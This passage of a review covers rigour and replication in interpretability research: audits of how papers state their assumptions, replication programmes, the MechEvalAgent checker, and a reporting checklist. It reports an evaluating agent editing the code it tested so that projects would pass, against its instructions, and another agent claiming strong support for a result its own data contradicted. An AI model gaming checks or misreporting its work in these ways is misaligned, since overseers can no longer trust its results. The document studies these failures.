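The two papers that separated scores from assumptions both critiqued existing methods. Lin and Liu argue that unstated assumptions delay correction. For example, SAE papers assumed that their latents were basic units, and Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

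The audit supports little beyond the claim that these ten papers had no dedicated section. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding. Even if the sample had been random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having one, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

Lin and Liu also extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no dedicated section. But the coders read only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which would hardly ever reveal a section in the main text. They agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as justification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

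A paper can also test an assumption without having a section on assumptions. The audit records no test of assumptions for the original IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness, one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu say a circuit paper should state.

The audit also contains factual errors. It says that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but they used a one-layer model. Its recommendation to state assumptions doesn't depend on its counts, though, because a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes, and writing the assumptions down takes little effort.

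### People who repeat experiments

Repeating someone else's experiment rarely leads to a publication, so a few groups have tried to make replication a job. In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety research. Many of its most interesting results came from running old experiments on newer models. The fellows also found that some papers had incomplete code or no public code, and that some settings differed from those in the paper.

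The group now plans to rerun selected experiments whenever a major model appears, spending up to about $5,000 per paper. It plans to start with one part-time undergraduate. Its sample list includes tests of whether models reveal their use of hints and whether they pass on traits through unrelated training data. The list has no circuit or SAE findings, so the effort may do little to check the claims here that most need it. Many interpretability methods also require a model's weights, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

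*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, recommends writing the code from scratch, exactly as the paper describes it, because rerunning released code should trivially give the same numbers. The team would favour papers that are influential, recent and affordable to repeat, that other research depends on, and that seem unlikely to hold up. Choosing papers this way is a sensible use of a small budget, but the resulting failure rate would be weak evidence about the field as a whole. The plan nevertheless predicts that most replications will find that everything works, with at most two minor problems. Under the plan, a failed replication is no more trustworthy than the original until someone finds the cause of the failure.

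Lan and colleagues propose a permanent public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, where researchers could post a small result about a published paper at any time and others could add to it. Advice that proves useful there would become guidelines, and the platform would record which experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on. If an SAE score turned out to be faulty, for example, readers could find the conclusions that rely on it. The proposal depends on busy researchers contributing work that brings them little credit.

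### Checks by AI agents

Automation could reduce the effort this work takes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that reads a paper or report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests them in new settings. The paper applies the system to 30 interpretability projects. An AI research agent produced 20 of these, half of them replications of published work, and people wrote the other ten.

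More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. Two thirds of the projects came from an AI agent, so these figures don't describe published papers. The scoring was also strict, since one failed item in any of three runs was enough for a project to count.

One agent, asked to replicate the IOI circuit, reported strong support for the published explanation even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative figure means that, on average, the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

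In another project, ablating the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, which became 0.72 in the rerun because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Among the human projects, one repository lacked the code for its probing experiments and its tests against attacks, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

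MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually evaluated AI-generated projects in less than half an hour and human ones in about an hour, while people often needed more than 3.35 hours for the human ones. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one human reviewer. In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the code it was testing so that the project would pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated this.

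### Why matching the published answer is a poor test

A common way to evaluate a research agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published paper, and the agent with the −4.2% circuit would have passed that check.

Haklay and colleagues tested this kind of evaluation on six published circuit analyses, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agents did fairly well, but Claude listed the IOI circuit's heads and their roles from memory when the researchers asked about it. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. For a less familiar task, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one without running any experiments.

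The agent relied at least partly on the evidence it was given, not only on memory. When Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the IOI results it saw with scrambled ones, its accuracy held up until about 70% of the signal was noise, then dropped sharply. Scoring an agent on whether it matches published findings also rewards it for repeating human mistakes, since some published labels for attention heads fit only part of the time. This scoring doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer, either. A system that designed its own follow-up experiments scored about the same as one that read a fixed set of results once.

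As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swap the weights of two attention heads that an agent has put in the same group. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. On most tasks, groups that scored well on this test also tended to match the published ones. The test needs no answer key, but it checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still misdescribe their function.

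*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 existing papers to test how reliably the team's own research agent carries out experiments, with human experts and a language model judging the results. This is safer than comparing conclusions alone if the judges look closely at the experiments, but if the agent remembers a paper, the published result can still guide its work. A more demanding test would use unpublished findings or networks with a newly planted circuit.

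### A checklist for reporting a new finding

Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill a required section with boilerplate. Most of the items below are therefore results that a reader can check. Their order matters because a problem with an early item can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. State the claim in one sentence. Say whether it is that information is present, that the model uses it, that certain components suffice, or that nothing important is missing.
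2. Report the method's score on a suitable null baseline, with the number of random runs and their spread.
3. Compare the method with the best simple alternative, and list the data, labels and tuning that each one received.
4. For a causal claim, describe an intervention that could have contradicted it, and what you predicted beforehand.
5. List the replacement values, token positions, components or connections, metric and averaging method. Repeat the main result with at least one other reasonable choice.
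6. List the assumptions that lead from the result to the explanation. Test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false.
7. Report how much of the behaviour remains unexplained, and show the worst inputs next to the average.
8. Give results for new data, other models and other seeds, including the ones where the finding failed.
9. Release code that someone else has run from a fresh installation and that produces every number in the paper.
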